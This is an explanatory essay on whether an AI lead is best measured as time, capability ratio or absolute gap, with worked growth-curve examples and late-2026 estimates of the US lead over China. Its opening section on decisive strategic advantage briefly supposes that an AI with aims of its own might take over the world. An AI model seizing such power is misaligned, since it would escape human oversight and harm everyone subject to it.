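# Whether decisive advantage depends on capability ratios, absolute differences or time leads

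## What a decisive advantage is and three ways to measure a lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world. Writers on AI strategy disagree about whether the country or company ahead in artificial intelligence could gain one, and part of the disagreement is about how to measure a lead. A lead can be measured as a length of time, a ratio or an absolute difference, and the gap between two rivals can grow on one measure while it shrinks on another.

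Policy advice already depends on which measure is used. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argued that the United States has enough of an advantage to "pace" AI, which means running research on the most advanced systems below its maximum speed while still deploying AI. Parrack's reason was that the real American edge over China is a roughly ninefold advantage in computing power, and that its research lead of a few months matters less. Two weeks later, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang put the head start at six to nine months, and the article instead advised Americans to settle their fears about AI so that they could move further ahead.

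Wang and Parrack barely differ on the facts. Wang also credits the United States with about seven times China's computing power, and Parrack accepts that the research lead is a matter of months. They disagree about which figure to plan around. A government that sees its lead as six months will expect a six-month slowdown to erase it, while one that sees its lead as nine times the computing power will expect to lose little, because it will still have the chips afterwards.

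### What counts as decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, domination may be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party may also need to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI that killed most of humanity but was destroyed in the process would not have held a decisive strategic advantage, and neither do two nuclear powers that can ruin each other.

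The level of capability needed for a decisive advantage also changes over time. The same entry gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Whether a capability is decisive depends on the holder's position relative to everyone else at the time, which is why the choice of measure matters.

Bostrom's definition concerns what the holder of a decisive advantage could do, not whether it would do it. Kokotajlo (2019) makes the same distinction in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A takeoff is the period in which AI progress accelerates from roughly human-level to far superhuman systems, and a soft takeoff is a gradual one. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain the advantage even in a soft takeoff at 30 percent or more, but left open whether it would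 choose to. A project whose AI did what its makers wanted might hold back and use its position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, while an AI with aims of its own might take over.

The usual historical case is the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but proposed international control of the weapons. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that the Western side could easily outvote the Soviet one on the Security Council. It is doubtful that the monopoly was ever decisive, because the United States had only a few bombs in the first year and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army. The same article reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep people from exploiting such an advantage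 would not restrain an AI. One of them is caution, which would lead most people to refuse to stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it.

A decisive advantage could also come from economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the leading AI country grows faster and faster until it produces more than 99 percent of global output, without aggression or breaking any international norm. The paper tentatively concludes that this could well happen, but only if the leader makes a concerted effort to stop diffusion, the spread of its ideas and technology to followers through publication, sale, copying or theft.

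### Time lead, capability ratio and absolute gap

Let $L$ be the leader's level on some stated scale and $F$ the follower's. The capability ratio is $L/F$ and the absolute gap is $L-F$. The time lead is the calendar time between the two, and it has two versions that people often confuse.

One measure of an AI model's capability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose the leader's best model has a time horizon of eight hours and the follower's best has a time horizon of two hours. The capability ratio is four, and the absolute difference is six hours.

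The time lead depends on how fast each side improves, so neither figure gives it. If the leader's time horizon is now eight hours and has been doubling every five months, it was two hours ten months ago, so the leader is ten months ahead looking back. If the follower's two-hour horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in fourteen months, so the leader is fourteen months ahead looking forward. The two leads are equal only if the follower takes as long to get from two hours to eight as the leader did. The backward-looking lead can be calculated from records alone, but the forward-looking one is a forecast.

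Any such forecast also depends on an assumption about what the leader does next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that for pacing, the useful question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Of two followers that are both six months behind today, one that advances mostly by copying may slow down when the leader does, while one that advances mostly on its own will not.

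Absolute amounts matter most when a fixed quantity is enough for some purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough computing power for one laboratory to match the American ones, not how much each country has in total. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 of the specialised chips known as GPUs, and CSIS judged that China could assemble that many despite a large overall disadvantage. A country with 200,000 chips against a rival's two million would be behind by a factor of ten and by 1.8 million chips, but would still have enough for the run. The number of chips needed for the run is a threshold, a level of capability at which something first becomes possible. Thresholds can rise. CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of GPUs by 2030 if the trend continues.

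### What the measures apply to

Computing power is the easiest quantity to count, but the result depends on what is included. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, said at a Harvard forum that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, the dominant American designer. He added that smuggling and remote access bring China's effective share closer to 40 percent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If both percentages have the same base, the American advantage is 25 to 1 based on production and 2.5 to 1 based on access.

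A country's lead in existing computing power can also differ from its lead in new computing power added each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from late 2025, put the American advantage in existing computing power at tenfold and cited a projection that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China in 2026. The article also equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. A year later, observers reported shorter leads of six to nine months. Diffusion is a likely reason, and the difference suggests that a lead in models can't be inferred directly from a lead in chips.

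Chips do more work when their software improves, so analysts often prefer to measure effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory with half its rival's chips and methods four times as efficient has twice the effective compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a chip in 2025 did the work of about 44 identical chips in 2019.

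That figure is for training runs of about $10^{19}$ operations, and it depends on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. A follower with fewer chips could then copy the leader's algorithm exactly and gain less from it. The ratio of effective compute between two countries would be larger than the ratio of their chips, even if both used the same algorithms.

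Both of these quantities are inputs. The simplest measure of what models can do is their score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gap between two good models shrinks as both approach the maximum, regardless of how much their abilities differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model that places AI systems and benchmarks of varying difficulty on a common scale. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no upper limit.

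Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It can give a very different lead from a capability score for the same two models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which does not affect pretraining loss. Since o3 led by capability score but neither model led by loss, a claim about a lead needs to state the scale it uses.

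Economic output is the broadest quantity and the least tied to laboratory research. It reflects factories, energy and labour, and it bears most directly on what a country could build or deploy.

### Logarithmic scales

Many of these quantities grow by multiplication, and researchers usually plot them on logarithmic scales, where equal steps stand for equal multiples. An order of magnitude is a step of ten. The step from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations is as long on the chart as the step from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$, though the second adds ten times as much computation. The rule behind this is

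$$\log L - \log F = \log(L/F).$$

An absolute difference on a logarithmic scale is therefore a ratio in the underlying quantity. For example, "one order of magnitude ahead" means ahead by a factor of ten, even though the phrase sounds like a difference.

Rating points work the same way. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent on the Elo scale wins about 90 percent of the time, or odds of roughly ten to one. Kokotajlo applied the scale to countries at war and guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. The gaps add up to about 800 points between Germany and Luxembourg, and the odds multiply to about a hundred to one.

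The Epoch Capabilities Index has this structure too. Epoch AI models the expected score $p$ of a system with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a slope particular to the benchmark. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, then equal $e^{\alpha(C-D)}$, so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor. How large the factor is depends on the test. A rise from 140 to 150 points takes the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on a benchmark called WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. In odds, that is a little more than a doubling on the first and about an eightfold rise on the second.

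The index has no natural zero. Epoch AI set its scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The ratio of those scores is 1.15, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Comparing capabilities by ratio requires a quantity with a real zero, such as the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

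Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 7-point gap is a lead of half a year. If the relationship between index scores and time horizons still holds, the same gap is also a ratio of about 2.6 in the length of task the models can complete.

### Whether a lead is growing and whether it is enough

Conversions like these work at a single moment. Over time, one measure can grow while another stays the same or shrinks, so people who agree on every number can disagree about whether the lead is growing. Forethought gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one, with both growing at the same exponential rate. If both double every thirty years, then after thirty years the ratio is still eight and Britain is still three doublings, or ninety years, behind, but the absolute gap has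 doubled.

They will also disagree about whether the lead is large enough to decide the outcome. Arithmetic does little to settle this, because the answer depends on what a lead lets its holder do. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of one to two years in models and winning on applications, by using weaker AI in robots, drones and missile targeting while the stronger American AI answers questions in data centres. The blog calls this very practical, but adds that the advantage in robots and drones will no longer look so impressive if American models become superintelligent while the Chinese ones are still approaching that threshold.

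## How the same two growth paths can show a widening or a narrowing lead

Suppose that over one year a leader's capability rises from 100 to 200 and a follower's rises from 50 to 120. The absolute gap grows from 50 to 80, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67.

The time lead could have grown or shrunk, because these four numbers don't determine how the leader got from one level to the next. If the leader added a steady 100 points a year, it was at 50 half a year before the start and passed 120 a fifth of the way through the year, so its lead, looking back, grew from 0.5 years to 0.8. If the leader doubled every year, it was at 50 a full year before the start and passed 120 after about three months, so its lead shrank from 1 year to 0.74.

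### A follower that repeats the leader's path

The measures are easier to tell apart if one of them stays fixed. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, but $\tau$ years later, so that $F(t) = L(t-\tau)$. The time lead is then always $\tau$, whether one looks back or forward. The absolute gap is whatever the leader has added in the last $\tau$ years, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(L-F) = L'(t) - L'(t-\tau).$$

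So the gap widens whenever the leader is adding more per year than it was $\tau$ years ago. For the ratio, what matters is the growth rate $g = L'/L$, the yearly increase as a fraction of the present level:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{L}{F} = g(t) - g(t-\tau).$$

The ratio widens only if the leader's percentage growth rate has risen, which is a much stronger condition than the absolute gap needs to widen. Whether it holds depends on the shape of the growth curve.

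| Growth of both sides | Absolute gap | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Falls towards 1 |
| Exponential | Grows in proportion to the leader's level | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Levelling off | Grows, then shrinks towards 0 | Falls towards 1 |

Under linear growth, capability rises by the same amount every year. If the leader and follower both gain 10 points a year and the follower is two years behind, the gap is always 20 points. The ratio of the leader's score to the follower's still falls, from 2 when the leader is at 40 to 1.1 when it is at 220.

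Under exponential growth the percentage rate is the constant, and the ratio follows from it directly:

$$\ln\frac{L}{F} = g\,\tau, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L}{F} = 2^{\tau/d},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. The log of the ratio is the growth rate times the time lead. With one doubling a year, a two-year lead is always a ratio of 4. The follower is always at a quarter of the leader's level, so the absolute gap is three quarters of that level and doubles every year too.

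Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential. The growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve runs off to infinity at a definite date. Forethought used it for the scenario in which one country outgrows the rest of the world, with the equation

$$L(t) = \frac{L_0}{1 - kL_0t}.$$

The limit comes at $T = 1/(kL_0)$, and a follower on the same path reaches its own limit at $T+\tau$. Dividing one curve by the other gives

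$$\frac{L}{F} = 1 + \frac{\tau}{T-t}.$$

Suppose a leader reaches its limit in year 10 and a follower reaches it in year 12. The leader starts with 12 units and the follower with 10, a ratio of only 1.2. In year 8 the leader has 60 units and the follower 30, a ratio of 2. In year 9.8 the leader has 600 and the follower about 55, a ratio of 11, though the time lead has been two years throughout.

Forethought's scenario has this structure. Its countries all follow the same equation with the same $k$ and differ only in their starting size, which means that they are all on one curve at different dates. The bigger country's share of world output goes towards 100 percent while the smaller country stays exactly as many years behind as it was at the beginning. (No real economy reaches infinity, so the equation can hold only until some physical limit slows the leader down. It also assumes that nothing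 spreads from leader to follower.)

The last shape is growth towards a ceiling. A common formula for it is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest at half the ceiling and then flattens. Suppose the ceiling is 100, the early growth rate is 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, and the follower is again two years behind. Early on, the leader is more than seven times as capable, but both levels are tiny, so the gap is only a point or two. The gap is largest when the leader is at 73 and the follower at 27. Four years later they are at 99.3 and 95.3. Judged by either the ratio or the difference, the lead now looks almost gone, although the follower is still two years behind. The time lead is also hard to measure by then, because an error of one point in the follower's score would change the estimate by two to three months.

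### The example of time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, provides figures for a worked example. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at just under an hour, and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

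Suppose a follower was six months behind the leader on both dates. When the leader was at one hour, with a seven-month doubling time, the ratio between them was $2^{6/7}$, or 1.8, so the follower was at 33 minutes and the gap was 27 minutes. When the leader is at 27 hours, with a 3.6-month doubling time, the ratio is $2^{6/3.6}$, or 3.2, so the follower is at 8.5 hours and the gap is more than 18 hours.

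If the ratio stays constant instead, the time lead shrinks. A ratio of 2 is one doubling, which was a lead of seven months in early 2025 and is a lead of 3.6 months in late 2026, so a follower that only kept the ratio constant would have cut its lag in time by about half. To keep the absolute gap at 27 minutes, it would have to be less than three days behind in late 2026.

The 1-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different sets of tasks. According to a notice added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, readings above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set then in use, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks. If both readings were on one scale, the rise would be 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. As a rough check, this falls between the two published doubling times, as expected if growth sped up over the period. The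 ratios of 1.8 and 3.2 are more reliable than the gaps because each depends only on the doubling time at its own date.

ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the same conclusion. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known exactly, though the figure often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio or the time lead, but it does change the absolute gap, so a gap of 18.5 hours could be 8 or 43. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger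 people, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It also rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown. The doubling time has since fallen, so growth has been faster than a single exponential and a six-month lead now corresponds to a larger ratio. But growth is still far slower than Forethought's equation implies. In that equation, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the level, so a horizon that doubled every seven months at one hour would double about every eight days at 27 hours.

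### Looking back and looking forward

A real follower grows at its own pace, so the two measures of the time lead differ. If a follower is behind by a factor of 3.2 and doubles every 5 months, while the leader has been doubling every 3.6 months, then the leader was at the follower's present level 6 months ago, but the follower will need more than 8 months to reach the leader's present level.

Economists met this problem long before AI researchers did. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, proposed comparing countries or groups by their "time distance", the number of years between the dates at which they reach the same level of income, life expectancy or anything else. Sicherl called the backward version ex-post and the forward version ex-ante. If both sides grow exponentially, at rates $g_L$ and $g_F$, then

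$$S_{\text{back}} = \frac{\ln(L/F)}{g_L}, \qquad S_{\text{forward}} = \frac{\ln(L/F)}{g_F}.$$

For linear growth, the same formulas hold with the absolute gap divided by the yearly increase. So when both sides speed up equally and the ratio between them stays the same, the time lead shrinks while the absolute gap grows faster than before. Sicherl thought it a serious defect of relative measures that they give the same value for a society where everyone's income is rising quickly and one where it has stalled.

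Sicherl's main example was the hourly pay of men and women in Finnish manufacturing, in marks at 1970 prices.

| Year | Men | Women | Gap | Ratio | Women's lag, looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5.24 | 3.66 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 11 years |
| 1976 | 7.37 | 5.37 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 7 years |
| 1981 | 7.38 | 5.63 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 11 years |

Between 1969 and 1976 the gap widened, while the ratio and the lag fell. Between 1976 and 1981 the gap and the ratio both fell, so by those two measures women were catching up, but their lag rose from 7 years back to 11. The lag grew because women's pay had almost stopped rising, in a range that men's pay had crossed in less than a year around 1970.

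The forward lag was longer, at 23 years. Sicherl projected that women's pay would not reach the men's 1973 level until 1996 if it kept growing at its recent rate of about 1.3 percent a year.

The Finnish figures illustrate a general property of the backward lag. By definition $L(t-S) = F(t)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 1 - \frac{F'(t)}{L'(t-S)}.$$

The backward lag shrinks if the follower is moving through its current level faster than the leader did. The leader's present speed is not in the formula. If the leader doubles its pace today, the change affects the gap and the ratio immediately, but it does not affect the backward lag until the follower reaches the levels at which the leader sped up.

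The choice of measure matters when estimating how a slowdown would affect a lead. Suppose a leader six months ahead stops completely and the follower continues along the leader's old path. The gap and the ratio start to fall at once, and the forward lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, falls by a month every month. But in the fifth month the backward lead is still six months, because the follower is reaching levels that the leader reached six months earlier. A month later the follower draws level. Comparing the follower's newest model with the leader's old ones measures only the backward lead, so it would have given no warning of this.

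Nor is the forward lead the time that the follower needs to catch up, since the leader normally keeps moving. Sicherl gave a separate formula for that:

$$S_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\ln(L/F)}{g_F - g_L},$$

which makes sense only if the follower grows faster. Return to the follower that is behind by a factor of 3.2, and let it double every 3 months against the leader's 3.6. It would reach the leader's present level in 5 months, but it would take 30 months to draw level. By then both would have time horizons of about 9,000 hours, more than four years of full-time work, if the leader started at 27 hours and both trends held. A follower that doubles every 5 months never catches up at all.

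Researchers have widely used the backward lag because it needs no forecast. Paprotny (2019), in *Global time lags in socio-economic development*, calculated it for 156 countries from 1920 to 2020 on nine indicators, including income per person, infant mortality and car use. The records for AI are less complete. METR warns that its results are not a complete list of the most capable models, and companies release models in steps, so it is often uncertain by weeks or months when a leader first reached a given level.

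### What changes when the scale does

The comparisons of gaps and ratios so far take the scale for granted. This is harmless for wages, since a mark is the same amount of money at any wage. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that it is much less safe for AI capability. Existing tests can usually rank models, but they can't establish that equal differences in score at different points on the scale reflect equal differences in capability.

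Lewis's best illustration uses METR's time horizons for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, this 426-minute gain was a greater advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was a good but not extraordinary step of 1.3 doublings.

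The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Lewis found that a model's time horizon doubles for roughly every 6 percentage points it gains in the share of METR's tasks completed, so steady exponential growth in the horizon is close to linear growth in the score. If a follower stays one doubling behind, the leader's horizon stays twice as long as the follower's. The leader's score stays about 6 percentage points higher, so the ratio of the leader's score to the follower's falls as both improve.

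Lewis leans towards measuring time horizons on a logarithmic scale rather than in plain hours, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A child might take weeks over a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour, but few people would say the student is several hundred times more able. The argument for plain hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis considers this reasonable but thinks time horizons are only loosely related to economic value in practice.

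Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, and found that it is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A leader ten times ahead in the first range would have had a far smaller real advantage than one ten times ahead in the second.

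Suppose the tests in the opening example establish only the order of the four results, which from lowest to highest are the follower's start, the leader's start, the follower's finish and the leader's finish. Any four increasing numbers can then label them. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 9, the gap grows from 1 to 6 and the ratio from 2 to 3. With the labels 1, 5, 6 and 7, the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 and the ratio from 5 to about 1.2. The choice of labels can therefore make the lead widen or narrow on both measures.

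School testing has the same difficulty. Lewis notes that when test designers combine exams for different ages into one scale, some methods stretch the upper end and others compress it, so the same pupils can seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older. The method can also affect whether the gap between two groups of pupils widens over their school years.

The backward lag escapes this problem. Let $\varphi$ be any relabelling that preserves order, so that a higher level always gets a higher label. Then

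$$L(t-S) = F(t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \varphi\big(L(t-S)\big) = \varphi\big(F(t)\big).$$

The date when the leader was at the follower's current level is the same on every such scale. In the example, the follower finishes above the leader's starting level, so it is less than a year behind on any of them. Sicherl noted this property in 1987 and considered it a strength of measuring leads in time. It is a greater strength for AI than for wages, because AI capability has no agreed unit.

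The forward lag has the same protection only once someone has fixed the follower's future path, and people usually project that path by extending a trend on a particular scale. For example, a follower may have gone from 4.25 hours to 8.5 hours in the past five months. It will reach 27 hours in a little over 8 months if it keeps doubling every five months, but in almost 22 months if it keeps adding 4.25 hours every five months.

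The backward lag's robustness also has a drawback, because the lag doesn't measure how much the leader gains in a month. A six-month lag is the same whether the leader's horizon rose by a factor of 1.8 in that time or by 3.2. To learn what the lead would allow its holder to do, we still have to look at what changed between the two levels, and that makes the scale matter again.

Relabelling helps only if everyone agrees on the order, and with several kinds of ability there may be no single order. One model can be better than another at writing software but worse at handling images. Even for one model, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A country could therefore be three months behind in coding and two years behind in something else, and any overall figure depends on how much weight each ability gets. Those weights can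 also shift unintentionally. Lewis points out that adding many difficult coding tests to a general index favours models that are good at coding.

The follower may not be on the leader's old path either. A follower whose model matches the leader's score from six months ago may have used far fewer chips or trained on the leader's outputs. In either case, the match doesn't imply that the follower will reach the leader's current level in another six months. If the leader starts keeping its ideas secret, as in Kokotajlo's model, a follower that has relied on copying could slow down when it reaches the level where the published ideas run out.

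## The American lead over China in late 2026, measured three ways

Estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese AI models three to nine months behind the best American ones, and American computing power at seven to ten times China's.

Few estimates of the lead in months compare the two countries directly. Most compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison is a fair substitute unless a Chinese company has a much better model that it keeps closed. There was little sign of one among the models released by spring 2026. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6.

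### The lead in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. Raschka took each leading open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

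This backward-looking lead depends heavily on the day of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, although neither model had changed, because this measure registers Chinese progress only when a new model is released. The American lead is therefore shorter when measured just after a Chinese release than just before it.

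Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging over many days. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date at which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favors the follower, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in only 5 percent of the statistical resamples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

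For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open model on that test was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In May, the US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same model four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

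Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, but he does not show how he derived the figure. Because it compares laboratories rather than released models, it could include work the public has not seen, which may be why it is at the high end.

### One model, several lags

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Chinese models look much closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular average of benchmark scores, than on broader or partly private sets of tests.

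| Chinese model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Lag on another set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch Capabilities Index) |

The first two lags in the middle column come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and both figures for Kimi K3 come from scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Raschka's method gives another figure for Kimi K3, 95 days at the time its weights were released.

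The results differ partly because the tests cover different skills. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and prefers to read the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 was strong on those tasks, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

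Another reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. CAISI found a similar split with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind. When CAISI ran V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public mathematics contest, both scored 96 percent. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

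CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so its findings call for some caution. But it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and both Epoch AI and the independent comparison of 17 benchmarks support the same conclusion. The evidence is therefore stronger for a lag of about six months in general ability than for one of two or three, at least for the models of mid-2026. For ordinary coding and office work, the shorter figure may be more relevant.

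All these lags are measured backward. scaling01 also tried to forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and which has an estimated score of 161 on Epoch AI's index. The trend for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, almost eight months after the release of Kimi K3. The backward lag on the same trend lines was six months. The forward lead is longer because Chinese models were improving more slowly than American ones on this index.

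### The lead as a ratio

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026) that the five largest American laboratories will have about ten times the computing power of the five largest Chinese ones. For the two countries as a whole, it projects a ratio of about eight to one. If both ratios refer to the same date and count the same chips, the top five laboratories' share of national computing power is about 25 percent larger in America than in China. China would therefore be slightly further behind in a race between laboratories than the national totals suggest.

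Wang's sevenfold estimate and the ninefold estimate behind Parrack's argument for pacing also compare whole countries. Smuggling and remote access could change the count so much that the differences between seven, eight and nine are probably not meaningful. Wang thinks the gap in computing power is still widening, and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

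The ratio is much smaller when it compares what models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. With a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, the ratio of task lengths is

$$2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74.$$

In Mozilla's fit, open models double faster than the frontier, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's more recent doubling time for the frontier was 3.6 months. At that rate, the same 4.4-month lag is a ratio of 2.3, and open models never catch up. The forecast of parity therefore depends on which estimate of the frontier's doubling time is used, and the two estimates differ by less than two months.

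### The gap in points

On Raschka's chart, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on 3 December, 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That number means little outside the Progress Index. Epoch AI's index has a longer record of the gap. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at about 7 points and three months. For January to May 2026, it was 8 points and four months. The later estimates of the absolute gap and the time lead are both slightly higher, but they cover only five months, while the earlier ones cover almost three years. The later points estimate also has a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, so the gap may not have grown. On 1 September, after Kimi K3's release, Mozilla put the gap at 5 points.

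On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means tenfold higher odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance. CAISI describes the same lead as eight months.

Percentages of an index score are harder to defend, because they mean little when the index has no natural zero. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), for example, reported in October that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

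### Closing and growing gaps in the headlines

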